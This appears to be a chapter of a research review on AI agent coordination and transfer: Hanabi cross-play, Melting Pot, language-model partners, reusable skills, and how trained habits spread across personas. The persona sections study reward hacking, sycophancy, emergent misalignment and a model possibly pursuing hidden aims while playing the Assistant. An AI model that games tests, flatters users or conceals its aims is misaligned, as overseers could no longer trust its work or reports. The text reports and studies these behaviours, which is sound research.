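The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of seeds, but many pairs share an agent. Eight agents make 28 pairs, and a weak agent lowers the scores of all seven pairs it belongs to. In one version that Wolski and colleagues trained, three of the eight agents were noticeably weak, so 18 of the 28 pairs included at least one of them. To estimate the standard error, the researchers put each agent in only one pair per version, which gives four independent results.

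This prevents a tester from treating 28 overlapping results as independent observations, which would make the interval too narrow, just as pooling runs does in a persona test. It doesn't reduce the weak agents' influence on the average, because the expected share of pairs that include one is the same either way.

### Other-Play and Hanabi

Hu and colleagues' main test used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses one of a limited number of hints to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The team builds five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and the game ends early after three mistakes.

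Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with SAD, a leading reinforcement learning method at the time, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with one another. They had learned to give hints meanings that only their training partners shared. For example, one agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second.

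Other-Play is a change to training that makes such codes useless. It looks for the strategy with the highest average score when a random relabelling is applied to the partner's strategy:

choose π to maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ

Here π₁ and π₂ are the strategy's instructions for the two players, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules and scores of the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so an agent that always chooses the fourth lever matches its relabelled partner only one time in nine. φ doesn't move the 0.9 lever, so two agents that choose it still score 0.9. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours, so one agent's red may be its partner's blue, and a code that depends on red stops working.

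The table gives the results for 12 agents per method. The "extra task" is predicting whether each card is safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

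The four methods look equally good in self-play, where their scores differ by less than 0.2 points, but their cross-play scores range from 2.5 to 22.1.

The last column should not replace the one before it. Self-play scores hardly varied between agents, so the worst agent in each group could almost certainly play Hanabi well and failed only with agents it had not trained with. Removing that agent hides the failure that cross-play is meant to find. Testers should therefore discard agents only for poor self-play, and should set the threshold before they see the cross-play results.

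Other-Play removes only the conventions that its relabelling disrupts. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works however the colours are shuffled. The designers must also know in advance which relabellings leave the game unchanged. This is easy for card colours but much harder for the messages between a coding agent and its reviewer.

### Partners trained by someone else

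Cross-play partners usually come from the same training method, so a good score may show only that agents trained by that method coordinate with one another. In the lever game, two agents that both choose the 0.9 lever coordinate perfectly in cross-play but would score nothing with most other agents.

Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents that learn in groups, places them with partners they didn't train with. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, trained populations of these partners only for testing. Developers can train new agents in the same game worlds for as long as they like, but the new agents don't meet the partners until the test. The 2021 version had more than 80 test scenarios, some cooperative, some competitive and many mixed.

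A scenario's score is the average reward of the agents under test. If six of them earn 60 points in total and two background agents earn 30, the score is 60/6 = 10. Leibo and colleagues suggest also checking whether the agents under test reduce the background agents' rewards, because the main score doesn't measure harm to others.

Melting Pot tests agents both as the majority of players and as the minority, because a developer may not know which they will be once deployed. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. When the agents under test are the majority, the scenario usually tests whether they keep cooperating alongside a few unfamiliar agents. When they are the minority, it often tests whether they can pick up the group's conventions.

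In a third kind of test, every player is a copy of the same agent. In one of the games, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries grow only if somebody cleans the river. An agent that never cleans could do well with players that do, but badly with copies of itself.

Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward were often less robust to unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues expanded the collection to over 50 game worlds and over 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles. They trained each method three times in each world.

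Researchers now often report both kinds of partner. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), for example, reports scores for self-play, cross-play between seeds, and cross-play with held-out partners.

### Whether different seeds are different enough

Two companies that implement the same method from a written description will make different choices about details the description leaves out. Most cross-play tests use one program with several seeds, on the assumption that this produces enough variety. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues published a direct test of that assumption, using Other-Play in Yokai, a newer cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi.

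The researchers made 22 implementations by varying details such as the type of network, the number of layers, the starting weights and whether the learning rate fell during training. They trained each implementation with eight seeds, producing 176 agents that each took up to nine hours to train. They discarded the 11 implementations with an average self-play score below 5.

Among the other 11, pairs from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17), and pairs from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). If the two averages were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.25 to +0.33, so changing the implementation probably lowered the score by less than 7%.

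This is encouraging for anyone who has the resources for only one implementation, but one team wrote all 22 implementations, and the 11 that remained used two closely related types of network. Wolski and colleagues also tested only one game, one training algorithm and one coordination method, Other-Play. Other-Play is designed to remove arbitrary choices, so a method that isn't could be more sensitive to implementation details.

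The older Hanabi results are less reassuring. Among agents trained with SAD and Other-Play, those with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, but those with more complicated networks developed different strategies and scored lower when paired. A tester who used only the simplest network would have missed this.

### Language models as partners

Language-model agents can play these games from a written description, without any training on them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses Cat & Dog, which resembles the lever game. Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or she can remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal but loses 5 points. The players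 can also give up for a small reward.

If both players know that "on" means cat, they earn 10 every time. But "on" could just as well mean dog, and strangers have no agreed code. Their safe choice is to remove the wall, which earns 10 − 5 = 5.

Hayler and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write programs that could play both roles. They treated each program as equivalent to one training run. The table shows average scores in four games. In both versions of Tiny Hanabi, the first player uses an action to signal which card they hold.

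| Game | Safe score | Program with itself | Two programs from one model | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Similar game, ten rounds | 50 | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best code | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equally good codes | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

The self-play gap is clear here, at about 10 points in Cat & Dog. Many programs set their code by listing the animals and the light's two settings in order and matching first with first, but they used different orders. Some put cat before dog and on before off, which matched "cat" with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which matched "cat" with "off". A program written from a German description could reverse the first code, since *Hund* comes before *Katze* alphabetically. The figures for two programs from one model are rough, because they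 rest on only three pairs per model.

The gap almost disappears in the last game, where nearly all the programs chose the code that follows alphabetical order, with action A meaning card 1 and action C meaning card 2. In the other version of Tiny Hanabi, only the reverse code earns full marks. Some programs still followed the alphabet, and the average score between models fell below the safe score. Action names can therefore help or hinder coordination between unfamiliar partners, a possibility that Other-Play leaves out by treating actions as unlabelled.

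Sharing all their weights doesn't give two copies of a model a shared signalling code. When the models chose each move themselves instead of writing a program, they sometimes failed even with a copy of the same model. In Cat & Dog, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 with its copy and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75. When GPT-5.2 was told in the prompt that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal.

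Newer models don't solve the problem reliably. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol only 11%.

Hayler and colleagues then added a shared instruction to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, which is roughly a verbal version of Other-Play. In a test of four models, all 16 pairings, including each model with itself, scored exactly 5. The instruction can also make agents too cautious. In the ten-round game, where players have time to establish a code, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 with a copy of itself without the instruction. With it, the model took the safe option in every round and scored 50.

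*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) found no such penalty for mixing models in full Hanabi. Teams made up entirely of o4-mini agents averaged 11.3 points, and teams of Grok 3 Mini agents averaged 14.9. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini agent and the rest o4-mini scored between those averages. If the agents had relied on a private code, the mixed teams would have scored below both.

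Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from one pair of models that are now old. In the five-player games, four of the five players were the same model. All the agents also used the same prompts and note-taking format, which separate companies might not share. The agents scored far below SAD's 24, so they may have had no efficient private code for an unfamiliar partner to disrupt.

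A model can also perform worse just because it has a partner. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models on mazes and found that many that did well alone did worse with an identical copy. The cross-play gap doesn't include this loss because it is measured from the self-play score, so a tester should also run the agent alone where the task allows it. When two different models worked together, the result depended heavily on which one started the conversation. The usual cross-play formula averages the two orders, so a tester should look at each order separately first.

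These results suggest testing the company's coding agent with reviewers built on several different models, and letting each side go first in some of the runs. If the agent does well only with reviewers built on its own model, the company should check the transcripts for an unstated convention, such as the silence about tests.

### Playing with people

Good cross-play between agents doesn't guarantee that an agent can work with people. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, without being told anything about either.

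The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in seed. With people, it averaged 9.15 and 85% of its games ended early because of mistakes, while the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 and 45% of its games ended early. In the 20 comparisons that used the same deck, the Other-Play agent won 15, tied two and lost three. A researcher who had seen only the cross-play score would have badly overestimated how well the self-play agent could play with people.

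Tests with people are slow, so researchers often use agents trained to imitate people instead. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) built such agents for Hanabi from a large collection of human games, but didn't test whether they play like people in live games, which it left to future work. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* uses both imitation agents and live participants in Overcooked, a cooking video game. Each participant plays 60-second rounds with agents from five different seeds, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run.

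There is less evidence about how language-model agents play these games with people. Hayler and colleagues found that language models matched human scores from an earlier study of a hint-giving game, but the models played with other models, not with people. Ramesh and colleagues leave play between people and language models to future work.

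## Handing a learned strategy to another agent or another task

Agents can save what they learn as text. After an agent fixes a difficult bug, it can write a note explaining how, and its developers can put that note in the next agent's prompt. Developers call these notes skills, lessons or workflows. The next agent needs no training to use one, so a tester can easily give the same note to an agent that has a different bug to fix, a different model or different software, and see whether it still helps.

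Some notes depend heavily on the case they came from. The company's coding agent might write, "The rounding error is in invoice.py, so convert the currency before adding the tax." Or it might write, "When two totals disagree, find every place that calculates the total before changing any of them." The first note will probably fix that bug faster, but it is useless for other bugs. The second might help with many bugs but leaves more of the work to the agent.

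### Matched, borrowed and irrelevant strategies

A transfer test runs the same tasks under several conditions:

- With no strategy, to see how often the agent succeeds anyway.
- With a matched strategy, written for that task or that kind of task.
- With a borrowed strategy, which comes from a different task, model or piece of software.
- With an irrelevant strategy of about the same length, to see what extra text does on its own.

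The tester can then calculate how much of the help carries over, using the retention formula with strategies in place of personas:

share kept = (borrowed − none) / (matched − none)

*EconSkills* (2026) compares the first two conditions for agents that look up live economic data on the web. On 100 new variants of familiar tasks, with three runs each, a matched skill raised success from 41.0% to 49.3%. Agents with the skill succeeded in 46 runs where agents without it failed, but failed in 21 runs where agents without it succeeded. The average doesn't show those 21 losses. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) warns that a skill with almost no average effect may still change many individual answers in both directions.

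Testing with irrelevant skills can show that an apparently useful skill library adds nothing. *SkillCenter* (2026) gave agents three irrelevant skills as a placebo, and skills chosen by keyword search never beat them. The one skill that a task needed made a decisive difference only when the model lacked the knowledge in it. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* used a finer control, changing a skill's name and contents separately. Renaming a skill changed little, but putting different contents under the same name eliminated the largest gains, so the agents were responding mainly to the contents.

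A tester also has to decide whether a person or the agent chooses the skill. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) runs each task with no skill, with skills that a person has selected, and with a library from which the agent must choose. The difference in performance between the last two conditions is what the agent loses by failing to find or recognise the right skill. Without the hand-selected condition, a tester could conclude that a strategy doesn't transfer when the agent had only failed to choose it.

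### A specific hint against a general skill

The most informative swap test is *FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, August 2026), which had Kimi-K2.6, an open model, try 2,401 Python programming tasks five times each. The model failed all five attempts on 832 of them. For each of those tasks, the same model read the failed attempts, the test results and the correct fix, then wrote a skill in four parts: when the skill applies, the principles a correct fix must follow, common pitfalls, and a procedure for investigating and repairing the problem.

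The skills were not supposed to mention the particular repository or bug. GPT-5.4 checked each skill and rejected it if a reader could have reconstructed the fix from it. In a sample that two people also checked, GPT-5.4 caught 78% of the leaks they agreed on, so some skills probably still revealed part of the answer.

For comparison, the researchers generated short hints specific to each task. Kimi then had five more attempts with a hint, with a skill or with no guidance. The researchers removed the hints and skills from the successful attempts, added those attempts to the training data for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and tested that model on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified.

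| Guidance | Failed tasks then solved | Small model's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 119 (14.3%) | 63.0% |
| Specific hint | 352 (42.3%) | 63.8% |
| General skill | 218 (26.2%) | 66.2% |

Hints led to far more solutions than skills did on the tasks the hints came from, but the model trained on the skill-guided solutions scored 2.4 points higher than the one trained on the hint-guided solutions. That difference is only 12 problems out of 500 and could be chance, although a larger model showed a similar gap.

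The swap test directly compares how well hints and skills transfer to another task. Lv and colleagues took the failed tasks from repositories with at least two of them. Kimi made one attempt at each with the task's own hint, its own skill, a hint from a sibling task in the same repository, or that sibling's skill. Again, a task's own hint worked better than its own skill. After the swap, skills worked better than hints, keeping 59.3% of their successes compared with 20.8% for hints.

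Suppose an agent solves 15 tasks in 100 with each task's own skill and 24 with its own hint, about the ratio in the table. It would then solve 9 with a sibling's skill and 5 with a sibling's hint. The agent would solve more tasks overall with skills than with hints if fewer than about 30% of the notes' future uses were on the original tasks.

The swap test had no unguided condition, so these percentages compare total successes, including tasks Kimi could have solved just by trying again. Since five more unguided attempts solved 14.3% of all the failed tasks, a single attempt should solve at least 2.9%. If a single unguided attempt solved 4 in 100 tasks in the invented example, skills would keep (9 − 4) / (15 − 4) = 45% of their gain over unguided attempts, and hints would keep (5 − 4) / (24 − 4) = 5%. Skills would still transfer better than hints, but 59.3% would overstate how much of their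 help carried over.

Sibling tasks also share a repository's code and conventions. Lv and colleagues acknowledge this and call their comparison conservative. It may be conservative about the gap between skills and hints, since familiar code could make a borrowed hint more useful too. But the 59.3% itself isn't a conservative figure, because a borrowed skill may depend on the shared conventions and do worse in an unrelated repository. Testing skills borrowed from other repositories would measure any drop.

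### Moving a strategy to another model

A stored strategy can also be a small trained model that helps a larger one. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yi, Lei and colleagues, May 2026) trained context managers, which edit the text an agent sees before each step. During a long web search, old results pile up, and agents forget requirements or repeat searches. The manager can delete, rewrite or merge earlier messages without changing the agent itself.

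The researchers trained one manager for each of four agents, then tried all four managers with those agents and four others. The test had 150 difficult search questions, each run three times. In 23 of the 28 pairings where the manager had trained with a different agent, the agent was more accurate with the manager than alone. The average relative gain across all 28 was 22.1%, compared with about 46% for the four agents with their own managers.

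The best borrowed manager, trained with DeepSeek-V3, raised Kimi-K2's accuracy from 18.6% to about 33.3%, a relative gain of 79.6%. A manager trained with Kimi itself raised it to 36.2%. But an untrained manager raised it to 28.0%, so most of the borrowed manager's benefit came from having any manager. Training with DeepSeek added only about 5 points, and training with Kimi about 8. Kimi was unusual in benefiting from an untrained manager, which lowered average accuracy across the four agents from 24.2% to 22.0%.

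Managers transferred best between agents that scored similarly on their own. The manager for GLM-4.5-Air, the strongest of the four, left an average of about 7,000 tokens in view, while the one for DeepSeek-V3, the weakest, left about 1,900. Yi and colleagues infer that stronger agents can use more of the original text and weaker ones need shorter notes. All four agents are now old, and the researchers did not test stronger ones extensively, partly because their small manager might lose details that such agents could use.

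### Exchanging skills between models and harnesses

A strategy can also depend on the harness, another name for an agent's scaffold. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) tested changes of both model and harness, using newer models, in *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills*. Their system, CDSE, builds a set of skills from the records of an agent's successes and failures. They swapped complete sets between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, keeping the harness fixed, and between the Claude Code and Codex harnesses, keeping the model fixed. The table shows the average gains across six benchmarks, in percentage points, compared with using no skills.

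| Receiving agent | Source of borrowed skills | Gain from own skills | Gain from borrowed skills | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.6 | 4.2 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | Codex | 7.6 | 3.3 | 43% |
| GLM-5.2 in Codex | Claude Code | 6.0 | 3.4 | 56% |

Borrowed skills gave roughly half the benefit of an agent's own, and scores rose in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was DeepSeek on SealQA, a search benchmark, where its own skills raised its score from 51.8% to 59.4% but GLM's lowered it to 48.5%. On a maths benchmark, DeepSeek scored higher with GLM's skills (71.6%) than with its own (69.1%). This result accounts for almost half of DeepSeek's total gain from borrowed skills, so the average gain of 4.2 points is a poor guide to any single task. The exchange did not test irrelevant skills for comparison,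 so some of the benefit may have come from having extra instructions of any kind.

Lv and colleagues found a more basic obstacle when they moved trained models between harnesses. A model trained only on records from the OpenHands harness tried to use OpenHands tools in Claude Code, where they don't exist. The researchers therefore added 100 Claude Code examples to every model's training data. The small model trained with skill-guided solutions then scored 62.6% on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, compared with 59.6% for the one trained without any recovered tasks. Some of the problem-solving behaviour carried over, but only after the model had learned the new tool format from examples.

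### When the baseline breaks

A transferred strategy can look excellent because the method it is compared with has stopped working. In *Strategist*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 to write small programs that decide which models to call, in what order and with what prompts, and to develop them on three small Qwen3 models. In a test published in November 2026, the researchers ran the programs on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 without changing the code or prompts.

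They compared each program with a leading standard method, such as having several copies of a model debate the answer, and reran that method on the same new model. A program won if it was more accurate by over 2 points or cheaper by over 2%, and no worse on the other measure. On GPT-5, the programs won on seven of ten benchmarks and lost on three, where accuracy was similar but costs were higher. On Gemini, the programs won on eight and were cheaper but less accurate on the other two.

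The size of those wins is less reliable than their number suggests, because some standard methods did far worse on GPT-5 than on the much smaller Qwen3 models.

| Benchmark | Standard method, Qwen3 | Standard method, GPT-5 | Strategist, Qwen3 | Strategist, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 86.5% | 31.0% | 87.0% | 89.5% |
| 2WikiMQA (multi-step questions) | 72.5% | 29.5% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
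| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 64.5% | 84.0% | 69.0% | 95.5% |
| ASDiv (school maths) | 95.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| MinervaMath (advanced maths) | 39.0% | 24.0% | 38.5% | 24.5% |

On AQuA-RAT, the paper reports a 189% relative improvement for the programs on GPT-5, but a lead of only half a point on Qwen3. Lu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that two of the standard methods returned malformed answers on GPT-5, which inflated the programs' advantage. The standard method for 2WikiMQA also dropped sharply on Gemini, to 21.5%, though the paper mentions malformed answers only for GPT-5.

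The TruthfulQA result is more convincing, because the standard method scored higher with GPT-5 and the program still beat it by 11.5 points. On MinervaMath, both methods scored much lower with GPT-5 than with Qwen3, so the program worked less well even though it ran without errors.

Lu, Xu and colleagues conclude that their programs capture the structure of the task rather than tricks specific to one model. The results are consistent with that but don't establish it. A program can be useful on a new model because it still returns readable answers, even if its reasoning strategy contributes nothing. To separate these two effects, the test would need a plain request to GPT-5 as a working baseline and a program from an unrelated task as a mismatched condition. The paper's separate test on ten unseen benchmarks doesn't establish the conclusion either, because GPT-6 refitted the programs to each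 benchmark with new prompts and practice questions.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) uses the receiving framework's own results without the skill as its baseline, which is a sensible choice for such tests. A tester should also read some of the baseline answers to check that the framework is working properly, especially if a stronger model scores lower than a weaker one.

### What makes a strategy brittle or transferable

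The best-supported sign of a brittle strategy is that it contains details of a single case. In the FailForge swap, hints about one bug lost most of their value on the next. When Lv and colleagues left out the check for leaked solutions, the small model's score fell from 66.2% to 63.6%, about the same as with hints. But hints and skills also differ in length and format, so the swap doesn't prove that generality alone made the difference.

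Zhao, Xu and colleagues tested which kinds of skill content carry over to a different task. They divided skills into four parts, took each part from a spreadsheet benchmark or a business-automation benchmark, and gave it to GLM-5.2 on five other benchmarks.

| Part | Contents | Benchmarks improved | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Planning, checking, deciding when to stop | 9 of 10 | +3.6 |
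| Experience | Advice for particular situations | 3 of 10 | 0.0 |
| Tool | How to use particular tools | 1 of 10 | −0.5 |
| Script | Programs to run | 1 of 10 | −0.7 |

Zhao, Xu and colleagues explain that planning and checking are useful in many tasks, while tools and programs have to suit the task at hand. This is plausible, but the agent opened the Tool and Script parts in at most 3% of tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would have helped if used. The scores may also be noisy. On one programming benchmark, the score fell by 3.9 points with a borrowed Script part that the agent opened in only 3% of tasks. Either the part's short description, which was always visible, hurt the agent's performance, or much of the drop was chance. The nine improvements out of ten are therefore better evidence for the Meta part than the size of any one gain.

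A strategy can also transfer poorly because it suits the quirks of one model. Yi and colleagues read transcripts of the pairings that did worse than expected. The manager trained with Qwen3-Max wrote its notes as structured reports, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to copy the report format and stop searching. When other agents' managers compressed GLM's context too heavily, GLM lost details it could have used. DeepSeek and Kimi scored about the same alone, but DeepSeek worked best with brief findings and document numbers, while Kimi benefited from a detailed search history. These explanations are the researchers' interpretation. Rerunning Gemini's searches with the same notes in a plainer format could test the explanation for its results.

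Strategies that transfer tend to describe a procedure, and they may transfer more safely if they state when to use it. *CORTEX* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2026) distinguishes an episode, which records one completed task, from a pattern, which keeps only the facts that decided the outcome, and a strategy, which is a procedure for finding an answer. In its example, a service lowers its minimum age from 50 to 45. An agent works out that a 47-year-old has become eligible, and it can reuse that conclusion for a 48-year-old. If the minimum then rises to 49, the conclusion is wrong for both people, but the procedure of checking which version of the rule applies is still sound.

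Keerthana and Gupta tested their system on synthetic cases, so their work is mainly an argument about design. There is little direct evidence that stating the conditions under which a skill applies makes it transfer better. FailForge's skills include these conditions, but its experiments removed whole steps of the method and never the conditions alone. The company could test this by writing a skill with and without the conditions, then having its coding agent try both versions on bugs where the procedure applies and bugs where it doesn't.

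## Why some behaviours spread across personas and others stay put

Training changes the weights that produce every persona a model can play, whereas a written skill leaves the model that reads it unchanged. Although training could therefore spread a habit to every persona, the habit can stay largely confined to the prompts it was trained under. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins under three of their prompts, the models almost never did so under any other.

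A proposed explanation is the persona hierarchy model, in which a language model's default persona also influences how it behaves in every other role. The other roles, called local personas, add to the default without fully replacing it. If the model is close to its default persona during training, the training changes the part that all roles share, and the habit spreads. If the prompt calls up a very different persona, the training may change only that local persona, and the habit stays there.

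The company's coding agent learned to run the tests under its default persona, so it should keep running them when a customer asks it to play a pirate. An agent that learned the habit while playing a pirate might lose it when it stops playing one.

### The persona selection model

The persona hierarchy model builds on a wider theory about what an AI assistant is. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, February 2026), like *The Assistant Axis*, describes the Assistant as one of many characters a model can play. It argues that a model learns these characters because it can't predict text well without imitating the people in it.

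Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. A programmer who adds security holes to code without being asked is probably careless or malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that in other areas too. If the user requested insecure code, the same answer is evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions. That would explain why Betley and colleagues found no wider misalignment in that case.

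The theory also applies to training that never demonstrates the behaviour. In an earlier experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. At one extreme, the model only simulates characters and has no aims of its own. At the other, the model has alien aims and plays the Assistant for as long as that serves them. The model might instead have a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. If developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a character who lies, or it could learn to switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't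 know. Studying either character's honesty would not reveal the switch.

One of their own experiments shows that the Assistant's traits can affect text the Assistant isn't writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message, which said the task would be a probability problem if a coin came up heads and poisoning a city's water supply if it came up tails. When the model continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many such pairs of tasks, the same model before post-training usually gave each result about half the time.

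Marks and colleagues list several possible explanations. In one of them, "persona leakage", post-training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes, perhaps under every persona. The persona hierarchy model depends on something like this leakage. Under the persona selection model, training changes the Assistant, but that doesn't by itself imply that an angel or a merchant played by the same language model will change too.

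### Measuring the distance from the default

Zhao and colleagues needed to measure how close each training prompt was to the default persona before they trained anything. They did it in four steps:

1. They put the prompt in front of 10,000 passages of ordinary web text.
2. For each passage, they recorded the model's internal activity at the last token of the input, just before the model would start to answer. This activity is a long list of numbers at each layer of the network.
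3. They averaged the 10,000 lists at each layer. The average is the prompt's persona vector.
4. They did the same with no system prompt to get the default persona vector, and compared the two at nine middle layers.

The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

distance = average over the nine layers of [1 − cos(prompt's vector, default vector)]

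The distances are small numbers. For the nerdy, playful mentor, it was 0.0221.

Behaviours tended to stay narrower when the training prompt was further from the default. The researchers calculated this correlation across the 15 training prompts for each of the four behaviours, and it averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Fewer than one in 10,000 random shuffles gave a correlation as high. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this as a correlation with similarity to the default, rather than distance from it.

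The relationship between prompt distance and narrowness is too loose for precise predictions. A correlation of 0.72 leaves about half the variation in narrowness unexplained. The rank correlations, which use only the order of the prompts, were lower (0.60 and 0.47), so a few very distant prompts may account for part of the effect. Zhao and colleagues say that the strength of the relationship varies between behaviours, and that developers can use distance to help rank training prompts but not to predict how far a given habit will spread.

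Distance also can't explain why one behaviour spreads further than another from the same prompt. Goblin mentions stayed with the nerdy mentor persona far more than reward hacking did, although its distance from the default was the same for both. A possible reason comes from Marks and colleagues' question about character. Playfulness is enough to explain why a mentor mentions goblins, but not why it cheats on a coding test, so the cheating may be stronger evidence about the model as a whole. Zhao and colleagues did not test this idea.

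### Tracing a habit to part of the input

If the explanation is right, broad and narrow habits should depend on different parts of the input. The system prompt changes with the persona, but every input ends with the assistant header, the same few tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two parts by activation patching. They ran the same input through the trained and untrained models. At one layer, and only at the chosen tokens, they replaced the trained model's activations with the untrained model's, then let the trained model finish its answer. If it showed the habit less often, the habit had depended partly on the activations they replaced.

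Patching the system prompt substantially reduced narrow goblin habits, while patching the assistant header had little effect. The model that had learned the habit as a helpful assistant showed the opposite pattern. For reward hacking, which spread more widely, the header mattered more in most models. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, patching the header at a single middle layer cut reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

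Part of this result was almost inevitable, because a habit that appears under every prompt can't depend entirely on the words of one of them. The shared header's large effect is more informative, since the habit could have depended on the user's message instead. But by the time the model reaches the header, it has combined information from everything before it. Patching there therefore shows that the habit passes through those tokens, but not that they store the default persona.

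### Moving a persona closer to the default

The correlation could have another explanation, so the researchers also tried to change how far a habit spread. They trained models in two stages, first with no system prompt and then with one of three persona prompts. When they taught the goblin habit in both stages, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. The table shows the underlying rates, averaged over the three prompts.

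| Training | Goblins, training persona | Goblins, other prompts | Sycophancy, training persona | Sycophancy, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% | 60.5% | 52.3% |
| Persona stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% | 67.1% | 46.1% |
| Default stage, then persona stage | 72.8% | 68.0% | 77.5% | 70.8% |

The default stage changed how later learning spread, but by less than the drop in narrowness from 63.5 to 4.8 suggests, because that stage had already spread goblins to every prompt. The gain from the persona stage is a fairer measure. After the default stage, the persona stage added 32.6 points under the training persona and 21.6 under the other prompts, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over, compared with almost none without the default stage.

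Teaching a different behaviour in each stage avoids the problem. Models first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, then learned sycophancy under a persona prompt. Their sycophancy had a narrowness of 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin stage. Narrowness fell for every pair of behaviours, but by varying amounts. The goblin stage also moved the personas' vectors closer to the default.

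Companies usually train models in several stages. If a company further fine-tunes its coding agent under one customer's persona, the agent's earlier training under the default persona could make any quirks it learns for that customer more likely to appear with other customers.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to answer 8,000 web texts under the nerdy-mentor prompt as it would with no system prompt. This stage taught none of the target behaviours. They then taught the model each behaviour under the mentor prompt and measured narrowness. For comparison, they also trained the mentor to answer like other personas.

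| First stage | Mentor's distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor answers like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor answers like an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor answers like a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo answers like an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

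The last row is a control that didn't involve the mentor. It hardly changed the mentor's distance, yet narrowness fell by 9 points for sycophancy and rose by 7.5 for reward hacking, so changes of that size mean little. Making the mentor answer like the default lowered narrowness by about 20 points for both behaviours, which is much more convincing.

The goblin result fits the theory less well. The mentor's distance from the default persona fell by 94%, but narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. The goblin behaviour still mostly stayed with the mentor when the two personas were almost identical by this measure, so something other than distance must have kept it there.

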